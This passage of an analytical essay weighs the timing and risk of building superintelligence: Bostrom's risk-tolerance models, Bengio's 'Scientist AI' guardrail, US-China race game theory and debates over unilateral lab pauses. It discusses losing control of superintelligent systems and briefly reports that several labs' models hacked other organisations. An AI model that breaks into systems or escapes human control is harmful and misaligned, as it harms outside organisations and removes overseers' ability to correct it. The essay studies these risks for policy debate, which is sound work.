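| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 67% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times as high | 96% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times as high | 98% |

With γ at 1, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction, but with γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls to about 4%. As people get richer, they gain less from further growth and have more to lose from extinction. With γ at 2, even unlimited consumption would raise welfare by only a sixth, so no amount of growth could justify a one-off extinction risk above about 14%.

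A longer life doesn't have the same limit, because an extra year with today's income is worth about as much as any other year. Suppose AI adds nothing to consumption but halves the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, and the planner discounts the future by 1% a year. The value of a life is then proportional to 1/(death rate + discount rate), so it rises by a third, from 1/0.02 to 1/0.015. The planner would accept a one-off risk of up to 25% in return. This is why, as Bostrom notes, Jones finds that people should tolerate far more risk if AI also reduces mortality.

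The promise of abundance is therefore a weak reason for people in rich countries to risk their lives on superintelligence. Extra consumption is worth much more to someone who can't afford enough food, but countries already know ways to reduce poverty without superintelligence. The share of the world's population in extreme poverty fell from over a third in 1990 to under a tenth in 2019. This leaves medicine as the main reason to build superintelligence quickly.

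### Whether intelligence is what medicine lacks

Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, and the process takes around ten years. A superintelligence might choose better drugs, but somebody would still have to test them in patients.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. This is a good point, because the number of patients needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, partly because the vaccines worked so well. But better drugs can't make every trial short. If a treatment causes harm only after ten years, a trial has to last ten years to detect it, unless researchers can predict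 the harm from earlier signs.

Delays in trials and production would weaken Bostrom's argument only slightly. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, since treatments need trials and then time to reach the whole world. In his main models, though, mortality drops as soon as superintelligence is launched. If the drop came ten years later, at his death rate about 22% of people would die before it, and average life expectancy would be about 1,100 years instead of 1,400. But the highest tolerable risk in his simplest model would fall only from 97.1% to 96.4%.

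The size of the eventual benefit matters much more. Demographers estimate that ending all deaths from cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy, because people who escape cancer die of something else. Living for centuries would require treatments that stop or reverse ageing. Drugs such as rapamycin lengthen the lives of mice, but nobody has shown that they do the same for people. So even if Amodei is right that AI will cure most major diseases within a decade, Bostrom's 1,400 years could remain out of reach. The benefit might then be closer to Bostrom's 20-year case, in which the tolerable risk is much lower and people lose much less by waiting.

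Some people die of diseases that doctors already know how to cure. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, although most cases have been curable for decades. Patients die because they don't get a diagnosis, can't afford the treatment or stop taking it. A superintelligence could help organise clinics, but so could more money and political effort.

### Whether narrower systems could deliver most of the benefit

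In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that people can have most of what they want from AI without building AGI. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Developers could build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three. AlphaFold, for example, is better than any person at predicting protein structures, but it does nothing else and pursues no goals.

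People can hold this position and still want rapid progress in medicine. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that almost everyone who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing wants better doctors and science from AI.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a system that could be general but would not act. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they describe a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One part produces theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. The system does not commit itself to the theory that seems best. It weights each theory by how well the data support it:

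P(answer) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory).

Suppose one theory of a disease is 70% likely to be true and implies a 90% chance that a drug will work, while another is 30% likely and implies a 20% chance. The system would calculate the drug's overall chance of working as 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. Scientists would then decide whether to run the trial. Bengio and colleagues also want to use the system as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an AI agent's next action would cause serious harm, and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

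The main objection is that a question-answering system is easy to turn into an agent. A user could ask which action would best achieve a goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again, or write a short program to do this automatically. Companies would have a strong commercial reason to do so, since an agent that runs a whole research project saves more labour than an adviser. Narrow and non-agentic AI therefore needs rules against adding autonomy, just as a ban on superintelligence needs rules against building it. Also, nobody has shown that a Scientist AI would be as capable as the agents the labs are already building.

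But narrower systems could weaken the case for speed without matching a superintelligence. If they made people live longer, fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom accepts this. He says that if people became confident that, even without AGI, age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI 50 years from now, after safety research had made the risk very small. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away. AlphaFold and rentosertib are modest evidence that narrower systems can help, and they are also the best evidence for Amodei's medical claims.

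### Gambling with other people's lives

Launching a superintelligence raises the problem of consent again, because whoever does it also chooses for everyone who would have refused, whereas a heart patient chooses surgery only for herself. Häggström suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom agrees that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, so he tries versions of his model in which each extra year matters less than the one before.

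People also have very different stakes. An 80-year-old in a rich country has about a 5% chance of dying within a year. If the risk falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's rule implies that she should want an immediate launch when the risk is below about 32%. A 40-year-old whose annual chance of dying is 0.2% should want to wait well over ten years if the risk starts at 20%. Bostrom argues that a policy that prioritizes the worst off should move faster, since the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the least time to wait. That is a serious moral argument, but it assumes they would get the treatments. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy would still rise at any risk below 77%, but the other nine would have taken the risk without benefiting.

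The reader who corrected Bostrom's published figure also points out a problem with averages in another comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom's simplest model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equal to certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, and the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave nobody to continue the human race. Bostrom replies that the model only calculates life expectancy, and that killing people deliberately may be morally different from allowing technology to advance. That distinction is a weaker defence for a company that launches the system than for a government that fails to stop it.

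People who want to build AI can reply that a halt also gambles with other people's lives. Patients who die during the delay didn't agree to it, and neither did people who might die in a pandemic that better AI could have prevented. Amodei adds that carefully built AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. If he is right that careful developers can make the risk very small, building is a much better gamble than it looks.

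This last reply is a reason to build carefully, which takes time. In the toy calculation, if the risk is now 5%, a two-year delay saves more of the people now alive only if it brings the risk below about 3.5%. Amodei presumably expects a reduction at least that large when he writes that an extra year or two of alignment work could "greatly reduce" the risk.

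## The argument that a rival country would build it anyway

Building carefully takes time, and a common objection to taking that time is that a rival country would not wait. Americans who raise it nearly always mean China. Their argument runs like this:

1. If we stop, they will carry on and build superintelligence.
2. Whoever has it first gains a lasting advantage over everyone else.
3. Their superintelligence would be worse for us than our own.
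4. So we must not stop.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known version of this argument in 2024. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful", in a passage quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, as Katzke and Futerman (2024) report in *The Manhattan Trap*.

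People in the AI industry often hold a looser version of premise 1. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin, of the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a "collective fatalism", the belief that somebody will eventually invent whatever can be invented. That may be true, but the argument works only if the rival would succeed soon. If China would take ten years longer on its own, stopping would delay the technology by ten years.

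The argument also leaves out the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both countries. Whether a country should race depends on how likely that is and how bad it would be compared with losing the race.

### A two-country game

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. The winner gains 100 points and the loser loses 50. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If both hold back, neither gains or loses anything. In a catastrophe, each country loses 1,000 points, whoever causes it. These numbers are invented for illustration.

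Let *p* be the chance that building superintelligence ends in catastrophe. A country that races alone can expect 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, and the country that holds back can expect −50(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*. If both race, each can expect 25(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, because 25 is the average of 100 and −50. The table gives one country's payoffs, and swapping the two countries' roles gives the other's.

| Risk of catastrophe | Both hold back | We race, they hold back | We hold back, they race | Both race | Type of game |
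|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 89 | −59.5 | 14.75 | Deadlock |
| 5% | 0 | 45 | −97.5 | −26.25 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 0 | −10 | −145 | −77.5 | Stag hunt |
| 10%, but 20% if both race | 0 | −10 | −145 | −180 | Holding back is always best |

If the risk is 1%, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both also prefer a race to mutual restraint, so neither would want a treaty even if it could trust the other to keep it.

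At 5%, racing is still each country's best choice whatever the other does, but if both race, each gets −26.25 instead of the 0 it would get if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is usually what people mean when they call AI an arms race. An agreement not to race would benefit both countries, but each would be tempted to break it because racing alone is worth 45.

At 10%, that temptation disappears, because racing against a country that holds back is worth −10. A country that expects its rival to hold back should therefore hold back too. If it expects the rival to race, it should still race, because racing is then worth −77.5 and holding back −145. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story about hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but must work together to catch a stag.

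In the last row, the risk doubles if both countries race, perhaps because both skimp on safety. Holding back is then the better choice even against a rival that races. With these payoffs, that is true whenever a race between the two raises the risk from 10% to more than about 16.6%.

#### How much trust a stag hunt requires

If the risk is the same however many countries race, the game turns from deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma at about 2.4% and into a stag hunt at about 9.1%. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a general rule for the second change. If winning is worth *W* and a catastrophe costs *D*, it happens when the risk reaches

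*W* / (*W* + *D*).

Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as winning would be good should therefore see the situation as a stag hunt even if the risk of catastrophe is only 1%. The formula doesn't include how bad losing would be, so fear of a Chinese victory cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

But that fear does make restraint harder. At a 10% risk, a country in the worked game should hold back only if it is at least 87% confident that its rival will too. At a 15% risk, it needs to be only about 50% confident. If the penalty for losing were 500 instead of 50, a country facing a 10% risk would have to be over 96% confident. The post concludes that an agreement is feasible in a stag hunt because neither side would want to break it. That is correct as game theory, but governments have rarely been 87% confident that a rival superpower would hold back.

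The two governments may also disagree about the risk. The race is a stag hunt only if both think the risk is high enough that each would rather hold back if the other does. If Washington puts the risk at 10% and Beijing at 5%, Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and Washington's best reply is to race as well.

Published estimates don't settle which game the countries are in. The medians from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 5% and 10%, are on either side of the 9.1% threshold, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is well within the range for deadlock. So people who disagree about racing China may be disagreeing about how hard superintelligence is to control.

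### Three models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, knowing that more safety slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. Enmity measures how much each team minds losing. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

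The table shows the probability of disaster when every team chooses its best response to the others. It applies the paper's formulas to a case in which differences in skill and in safety can matter equally.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

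Less hostility reduces the danger. More competitors usually increase it, and so does knowing how capable the teams are, because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to cut corners. Openness about capabilities could therefore make a race more dangerous, although Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also make trust harder to build.

The teams in their model have no way to agree that nobody will build the AI, so the model can't show whether rivals who trusted each other would hold back altogether, which is the central question in a stag hunt.

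Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of people who want to race. They suppose that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. They argue that if these assumptions are true, a race would be extremely dangerous.

The first danger is war. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, a rival about to build it would be a mortal threat, and a limited attack on the rival's data centres might seem less dangerous than letting it finish. Security good enough to stop China from stealing the American system would protect the US lead but give China more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

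The second danger is losing control of the system. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability, since other countries could keep up with gradual progress. A sudden jump, however, leaves little time to develop methods of control. The third danger is that even a controlled system would give a few people overwhelming power within their own country. A government that raced to protect democracy would build the system quickly and in secret, without giving the public a say.

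Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries face a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The table in the paper matches this description only if the first number in each cell belongs to the column player.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it is more than 11% confident that its rival will too. The worked game above is also a stag hunt at a 10% risk, but it requires 87% confidence, so the paper's optimism depends heavily on its choice of numbers.

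The paper also has a good example of why a government might still race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence. If they don't build it, they see a 20% chance that China will, and they expect that to end in either a loss of control or Chinese domination, which they consider equally bad. Leaders who care only about national survival would take the 10% risk, even though it endangers everyone.

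A supporter of racing could reply that the winner's advantage need only be large, not decisive. A smaller advantage would make the loser less likely to attack and might make progress more gradual. But it would also make losing less terrible, which would weaken the reason to race.

Roussel and colleagues model two states that can either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause, with no risk but a lower chance of winning. They measure the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning safely. Full hostility means that the loser gets nothing. Their formulas give the following results for two equally capable states.

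| Conditions | Both race if catastrophe costs less than | Trust decides | Both pause if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hostility, little uncertainty about the technology | 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | 8.9 |
| Full hostility, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 0.8–2.2 | 2.2 |
| Less hostility, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 0.8–5.9 | 5.9 |

A pause is easier when the technology is uncertain, because cutting corners is then less likely to determine who wins. The catastrophe in the worked game converts to a loss of about 6.3 on this scale. At that level, whether the states pause would depend on how much they trust each other under the first set of conditions, and both would pause under the other two.

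Roussel and colleagues also find a situation in which the leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake. An American lead might therefore make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing.

The model's main weakness is its definition of a pause. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but safely. This is closer to careful development than to a prohibition, and its safety is an assumption. The 15% is also an assumption, based on expert surveys about a range of catastrophes.

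A 2025 model from RAND, an American research organisation, gives less reason to hope for restraint. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon assume that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI and that each can choose only whether to accelerate. They expect incentives to favour acceleration until countries can coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the risks. Cooperation becomes more stable if the perceived downsides of acceleration outweigh the benefit of being first. Root (2026), in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risks to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

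The models contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because they assume different conditions. Racing looks attractive if somebody is bound to build the system or if catastrophe is not much worse than losing the race. If both countries can abstain and both fear catastrophe far more than losing, restraint looks better. Game theory can't show which conditions apply to the United States and China.

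### How far Chinese labs trail

According to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, Amodei wrote in his November essay that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile write-up of the essay, reports that he also described American labs as rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Other observers see a wider gap between America and China. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a Chinese strategy of accepting a lag for the next ten years because America has more compute. China would hope to keep the lag to one or two years, instead of four or five, by smuggling in chips and stealing American advances. In September, Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, judged that China was too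 far behind for a slowdown to endanger the West's lead.

Some of this disagreement may come from comparing different models. A comparison of released models would miss any that the labs haven't released, and Anthropic has now put new frontier releases on hold. Amodei also has a reason to stress how close the race is, because he supports bills to tighten chip export controls. But unlike most commentators, he sees unreleased American models.

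If China stays within nine months of the US by copying stolen or published American advances, an American halt would slow China down too, perhaps by a lot. This weakens premise 1 but doesn't refute it, because Chinese labs have capable researchers and their own chips. ChinaTalk wrote that two of the leading Chinese labs, Zhipu and Moonshot, were still "turning the crank" in September.

A nine-month lead could still be decisive if AI takes over AI research. Suppose the leader's automated researchers work four times as fast as its staff did, and its rival gets the same ability nine months later. In those nine months, the leader does as much research as its staff would have done in three years. This is the best argument for premise 2, but it assumes that the rival can't steal the system, that research doesn't run short of compute, and that the leader is willing to let AI take over the research,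 the process Amodei considers most dangerous.

### Whether China's leaders want superintelligence

Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder wants AGI. Their plans don't show what the Chinese government wants, any more than OpenAI's plans show what the White House wants.

Astral Codex Ten argues that China's leaders don't really believe in superintelligence or recursive self-improvement. If they did, they would be far more worried about an American lead of one or two years. They seem to be betting on applications instead, on the view that China could win by putting weaker AI into its robots, drones and missile-targeting systems even if America has cleverer AI in its data centres.

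Xi Jinping's public statements fit this reading fairly well. In Shanghai in July 2026, he urged countries to use open-source AI, offered to help developing nations build their own capabilities, and said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). But a government secretly racing to build superintelligence might say the same things, and open models also help China win customers from American companies.

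If China's leaders don't believe in superintelligence, they aren't racing to build it, and the United States loses much of its reason to race. Katzke and Futerman add that an American crash programme could convince them to start. But leaders who don't believe in superintelligence won't fear losing control of it either. They could let their companies keep working towards it without seeing that work as a race, and they would see little reason to sign a treaty against it.

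The commentator Richard Hanania asks why China, which readily suppresses anything it considers harmful, has not already tried to slow AI down. Its leaders may not believe AI is dangerous, or they may see the danger but fear falling behind, as American leaders do. Their views may also be changing. The post on the prisoner's dilemma notes that Xi mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a recent speech.

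The Chinese reaction to Amodei's September essay was hostile, at least in the state press. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. He also says Xi called it a "Cold War playbook", but that claim is much more important and needs better evidence than a secondhand remark in a newsletter.

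Chinese readers understandably doubted that Amodei was proposing a slowdown for everyone's benefit. He has argued for denying China advanced chips, and in *Machines of Loving Grace* he wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". Their reaction is therefore only weak evidence that China would refuse a deal offered by the American government on equal terms.

### Trump's refusal to slow down

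On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay, President Trump played down the need to check AI development. He said he was worried about losing America's edge over China and that winning would help address the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that he told reporters whoever wins with AI wins. Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies consider the warnings overblown or self-serving.

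He still held this view on 19 November, when he spoke to Asian and Pacific leaders at a meeting chaired by Xi in Shenzhen. He called superintelligence "almost completely good" and said people must manage its bad elements very carefully, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). But he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would control or stifle the technology.

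Winning the race could plausibly reduce some of the risks. A country with the best AI could defend itself better against a rival's cyberattacks or weapons. But winning would not protect anyone from an American system that its own developers couldn't control, and hurrying would make such a loss of control more likely.

Trump's position also gives Chinese leaders their own version of premise 1. An official in Beijing who wanted to slow down would have to explain why China should hold back when the American president has promised not to. Each government can cite the other's refusal as proof that the other would build superintelligence anyway, and both can be right as long as neither changes its position. This is the bad outcome in the stag hunt, in which both countries race although both would rather not.

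Roussel and colleagues think restraint is becoming more likely because governments increasingly recognise the danger. They cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park and the new AI safety institutes. Most of these events date from 2023 and 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. But The Business Times reports that large Democratic gains in the November midterms and growing public concern have made safety legislation more likely. The two governments have also agreed to hold talks on AI.

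### Whether the United States can afford to spend its lead

A country that is ahead can slow down for a while and still win. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing America's lead. This position is attractive because it accepts all three premises of the race argument but rejects the conclusion that the United States can't slow down.

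The worked game can show when such caution helps. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning if both countries race at full speed, and that superintelligence carries a 10% risk whoever builds it. The expected payoff for the United States is then 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−145), or −37. Now suppose it slows down for safety work, which cuts its chance of winning to 70% and leaves the risk from a Chinese system unchanged. Slowing down improves its expected payoff if the work reduces the risk from an American system to below about 8.2%. If the delay cuts the chance of winning to 60%, the risk has to fall below about 5.9%. The case for caution thus depends on how much each month of safety work reduces the risk and how much of the lead it uses up.

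By Amodei's own figures, the American lead over China is six to 12 months. That is too short for the extra year or two of safety work he hopes for, unless China also slowed down or fell further behind. His proposed waiting period would fit within this period. Gould and Bostock expect a 60-day wait to cause a four-month delay, which would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead.

People who oppose using the lead to slow down point out that nobody knows how long the lead is. A government that believed it was 12 months ahead, but was really only three, would lose its lead with a four-month delay and might not notice until too late. Theft could also erase the lead overnight, since copying a model's weights gives the thief the trained model without paying to train it. The Soviet Union obtained important information even from the Manhattan Project.

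But if a lead can vanish overnight, a country can't rely on racing to keep it, and time spent on security may protect more of the lead than it uses up. Anthropic gave tighter security around its next model's weights as one reason for its six-week delay. A lead is also of little use to anyone if the country that holds it loses control of what it builds, so a government that refuses ever to give up any of its lead is considering only the risk of losing to a rival.

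In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller recommend a policy that depends less on knowing who is ahead. They think the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster during the race, and not try to win the race or slow it. That would include making its AI systems more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. These preparations would make losing a race less dangerous and so reduce the pressure to race. They would offer much less protection against a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

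## Whether one company should stop on its own

A company that considers its own work dangerous faces a smaller version of the race between countries. Rodriguez explains that its rivals can use every week it holds back to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. No company wants to slow down first, even if they all think a slowdown would make AI safer. In *Special Report*, the podcaster Liron Shapira replays a January 2026 interview with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would join. He said "I think so," but added that coordination would be hard.

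Some developers argue that a careful company would make AI more dangerous by stopping alone, because its presence at the frontier improves how other companies behave.

### The Race to the Top

Amodei calls this idea the "Race to the Top", and in his November essay he describes how it is supposed to work. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, so competitors feel pressure to match them. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. He stresses that he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

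His main evidence comes from recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the method but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits value.

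Safety policies are a better-documented example. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. OpenAI published a similar policy within three months and Google DeepMind within eight. In September 2026 Altman quickly promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. But Mowshowitz reports that the labs are not giving evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implies, partly because they want to hide intellectual property.

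Openness about accidents has spread less evenly. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each announced between 21 July and 5 August 2026 that their models had hacked other organisations. Google did not disclose three break-ins from May until 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

Amodei concedes that the strategy involves a tension, because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also accelerates the field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the approach, and says the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. He adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is behind. *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) discusses a less flexible position,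 taken in a September article by Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, titled "You can't do safety from second place". If Amodei's footnote is right, Anthropic could fall behind and keep some of its influence.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the first company to build superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is the careful one and a 20% chance if it is any other. If the careful company takes part and has a 40% chance of coming first, the overall risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20%, or 16%. If it stays out, the risk is 20%. Taking part therefore lowers the risk unless the extra competition makes everyone hurry and adds more than four percentage points. If the careful company's example also cuts the others' risk from 20% to 15%, the overall risk falls to 13%, and taking part would do harm only if the extra competition added more than seven points. The argument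 depends on how much the competition adds to the risk and how much the example reduces it, and nobody has measured either effect.

### Alexander's case against stopping alone

In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*, which began a long dispute among people who mostly agree that superintelligence is dangerous. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", a strategy that asks companies, employees and countries to stop whether or not others do. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Alexander says the strategy would have even alignment researchers quit, and complains that it has no plan for what happens if the race continues.

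He compares two other plans. Plan A, which he would prefer, is a global pause. Plan C is for a world in which nobody manages to arrange one. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarises Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). The careful companies first extend their lead over the others. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves and concentrate on making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

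Alexander thinks Plan A will probably fail, so many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on Plan C. If the careful companies have already stopped, nobody is left to carry it out. Mowshowitz considers the likely failure of Plan A Alexander's strongest point. He accepts that SURA would damage Plan C if everybody followed it, but doubts that one more resignation does. He thinks people who leave the labs and raise the alarm clearly make a difference.

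Past resignations have had very different effects. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now publishes influential forecasts and proposals for slowing AI. Amodei also left OpenAI and started a competitor.

Plan C depends on the careful companies having a long enough lead. Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25%, and at a little less than half that if companies carried out a very good version of Plan C. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that it was "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment alone with a lead of six to 12 months. The careful companies would have only until the nearest company outside their agreement caught up. That could be even less than six months if an American frontier company refused to join, since Amodei says these companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

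A company that stops doesn't necessarily lose its whole lead to its rivals, though. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese labs would have less to copy if American ones slowed down, and the same should apply to some extent among American companies.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Alexander chose a weak position to argue against. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) says Alexander admits this late in his own post. Alexander had made a similar complaint about other people earlier in the year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary supporter proposes a pause that both America and China would join, and an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral one.

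Irving describes a pause that a company could reverse. A frontier lab announces that it has stopped all frontier training runs, and perhaps also its small-scale research on capabilities. It defines the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. It also offers to work with other companies and countries to adapt the definition. It keeps its staff and moves them to alignment and product work. If others don't pause in response, the lab resumes training.

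A short pause can reduce the expected risk even when others are unlikely to follow. In the earlier example, the risk rose by four points, from 16% to 20%, if the careful company left for good and nobody followed. Suppose the risk would fall by five points if everyone stopped. Leaving for good then reduces the expected risk only if the chance that others follow is above 4 / (4 + 5), or about 44%. Now suppose a short pause that nobody follows loses the company a little of its lead and adds only half a point of risk. If the risk would still fall by five points when others follow, the pause reduces the expected risk as long as the chance of that is above 0.5 / (0.5 + 5), or about 9%.

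A limited pause could be less likely to persuade rivals to pause too, because they may just wait if they know the company will resume. A longer pause would put more pressure on them but would harm the company more if it failed.

A company could instead promise to pause if the others do. Irving denies that this is always easier than stopping alone, even though it requires nothing at first. The company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really stopped, or were about to, and he doesn't think companies tend to act on such evidence. By contrast, a company always knows whether it has stopped its own training. Hassabis's answer to Bloomberg shows the weakness of a conditional offer, because it required nothing of Google until somebody had persuaded everyone else.

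### Whether taking part is wrong in itself

The arguments so far concern results, but other critics think people shouldn't help to build something that might kill everyone, even if it would exist without them. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." Mowshowitz completely rejects the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, though he doesn't base his ethics on absolute duties and accepts that the benefits might sometimes justify a wrong.

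The usual form of that excuse is "if I leave, someone worse takes my place". Whether this is true depends on the job. If an engineer who makes training faster quits, the replacement will probably be slightly less able, so the work will slow down a little. If an alignment researcher quits, training may continue at the same speed with less safety work. SURA, as Alexander describes it, gives both the same advice, which is odd. For a company, the excuse is only partly true, because no rival would take over exactly the same staff, methods and influence.

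Even if a less careful company would take its place, a company may not be justified in continuing. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously. Someone who looks only at results would tell him to accept. Williams used the case to argue that people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do.

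George had a better excuse than a company that tries to lead the field, because he would have done the work more slowly than his replacement. The company adds speed, so it has to show that its influence and care make up for that.

Buterin objects that anyone who is sure they are the good side can make the same excuse. He borrows a distinction from an essay Alexander wrote in the 2010s, between "asymmetric" weapons such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, and symmetric ones such as violence, which work equally well for both sides. Buterin thinks Plan C is symmetric and amounts in practice to the openly nationalist plan of racing ahead because "we are the good guys", although he claims only medium confidence in any of this. The industry's history gives him some support. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders wanted a safer alternative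 to OpenAI, and each new company became another competitor.

Alexander answered Buterin with several analogies, which *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reproduces. He agrees that everyone should first try to strike a bargain, but he doesn't think the better side should surrender if that fails. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to lay down its arms on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

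In one analogy from Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, drug cartels plan to overthrow the Mexican government. A group of citizens raises a second army to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the second army or arrest it too.

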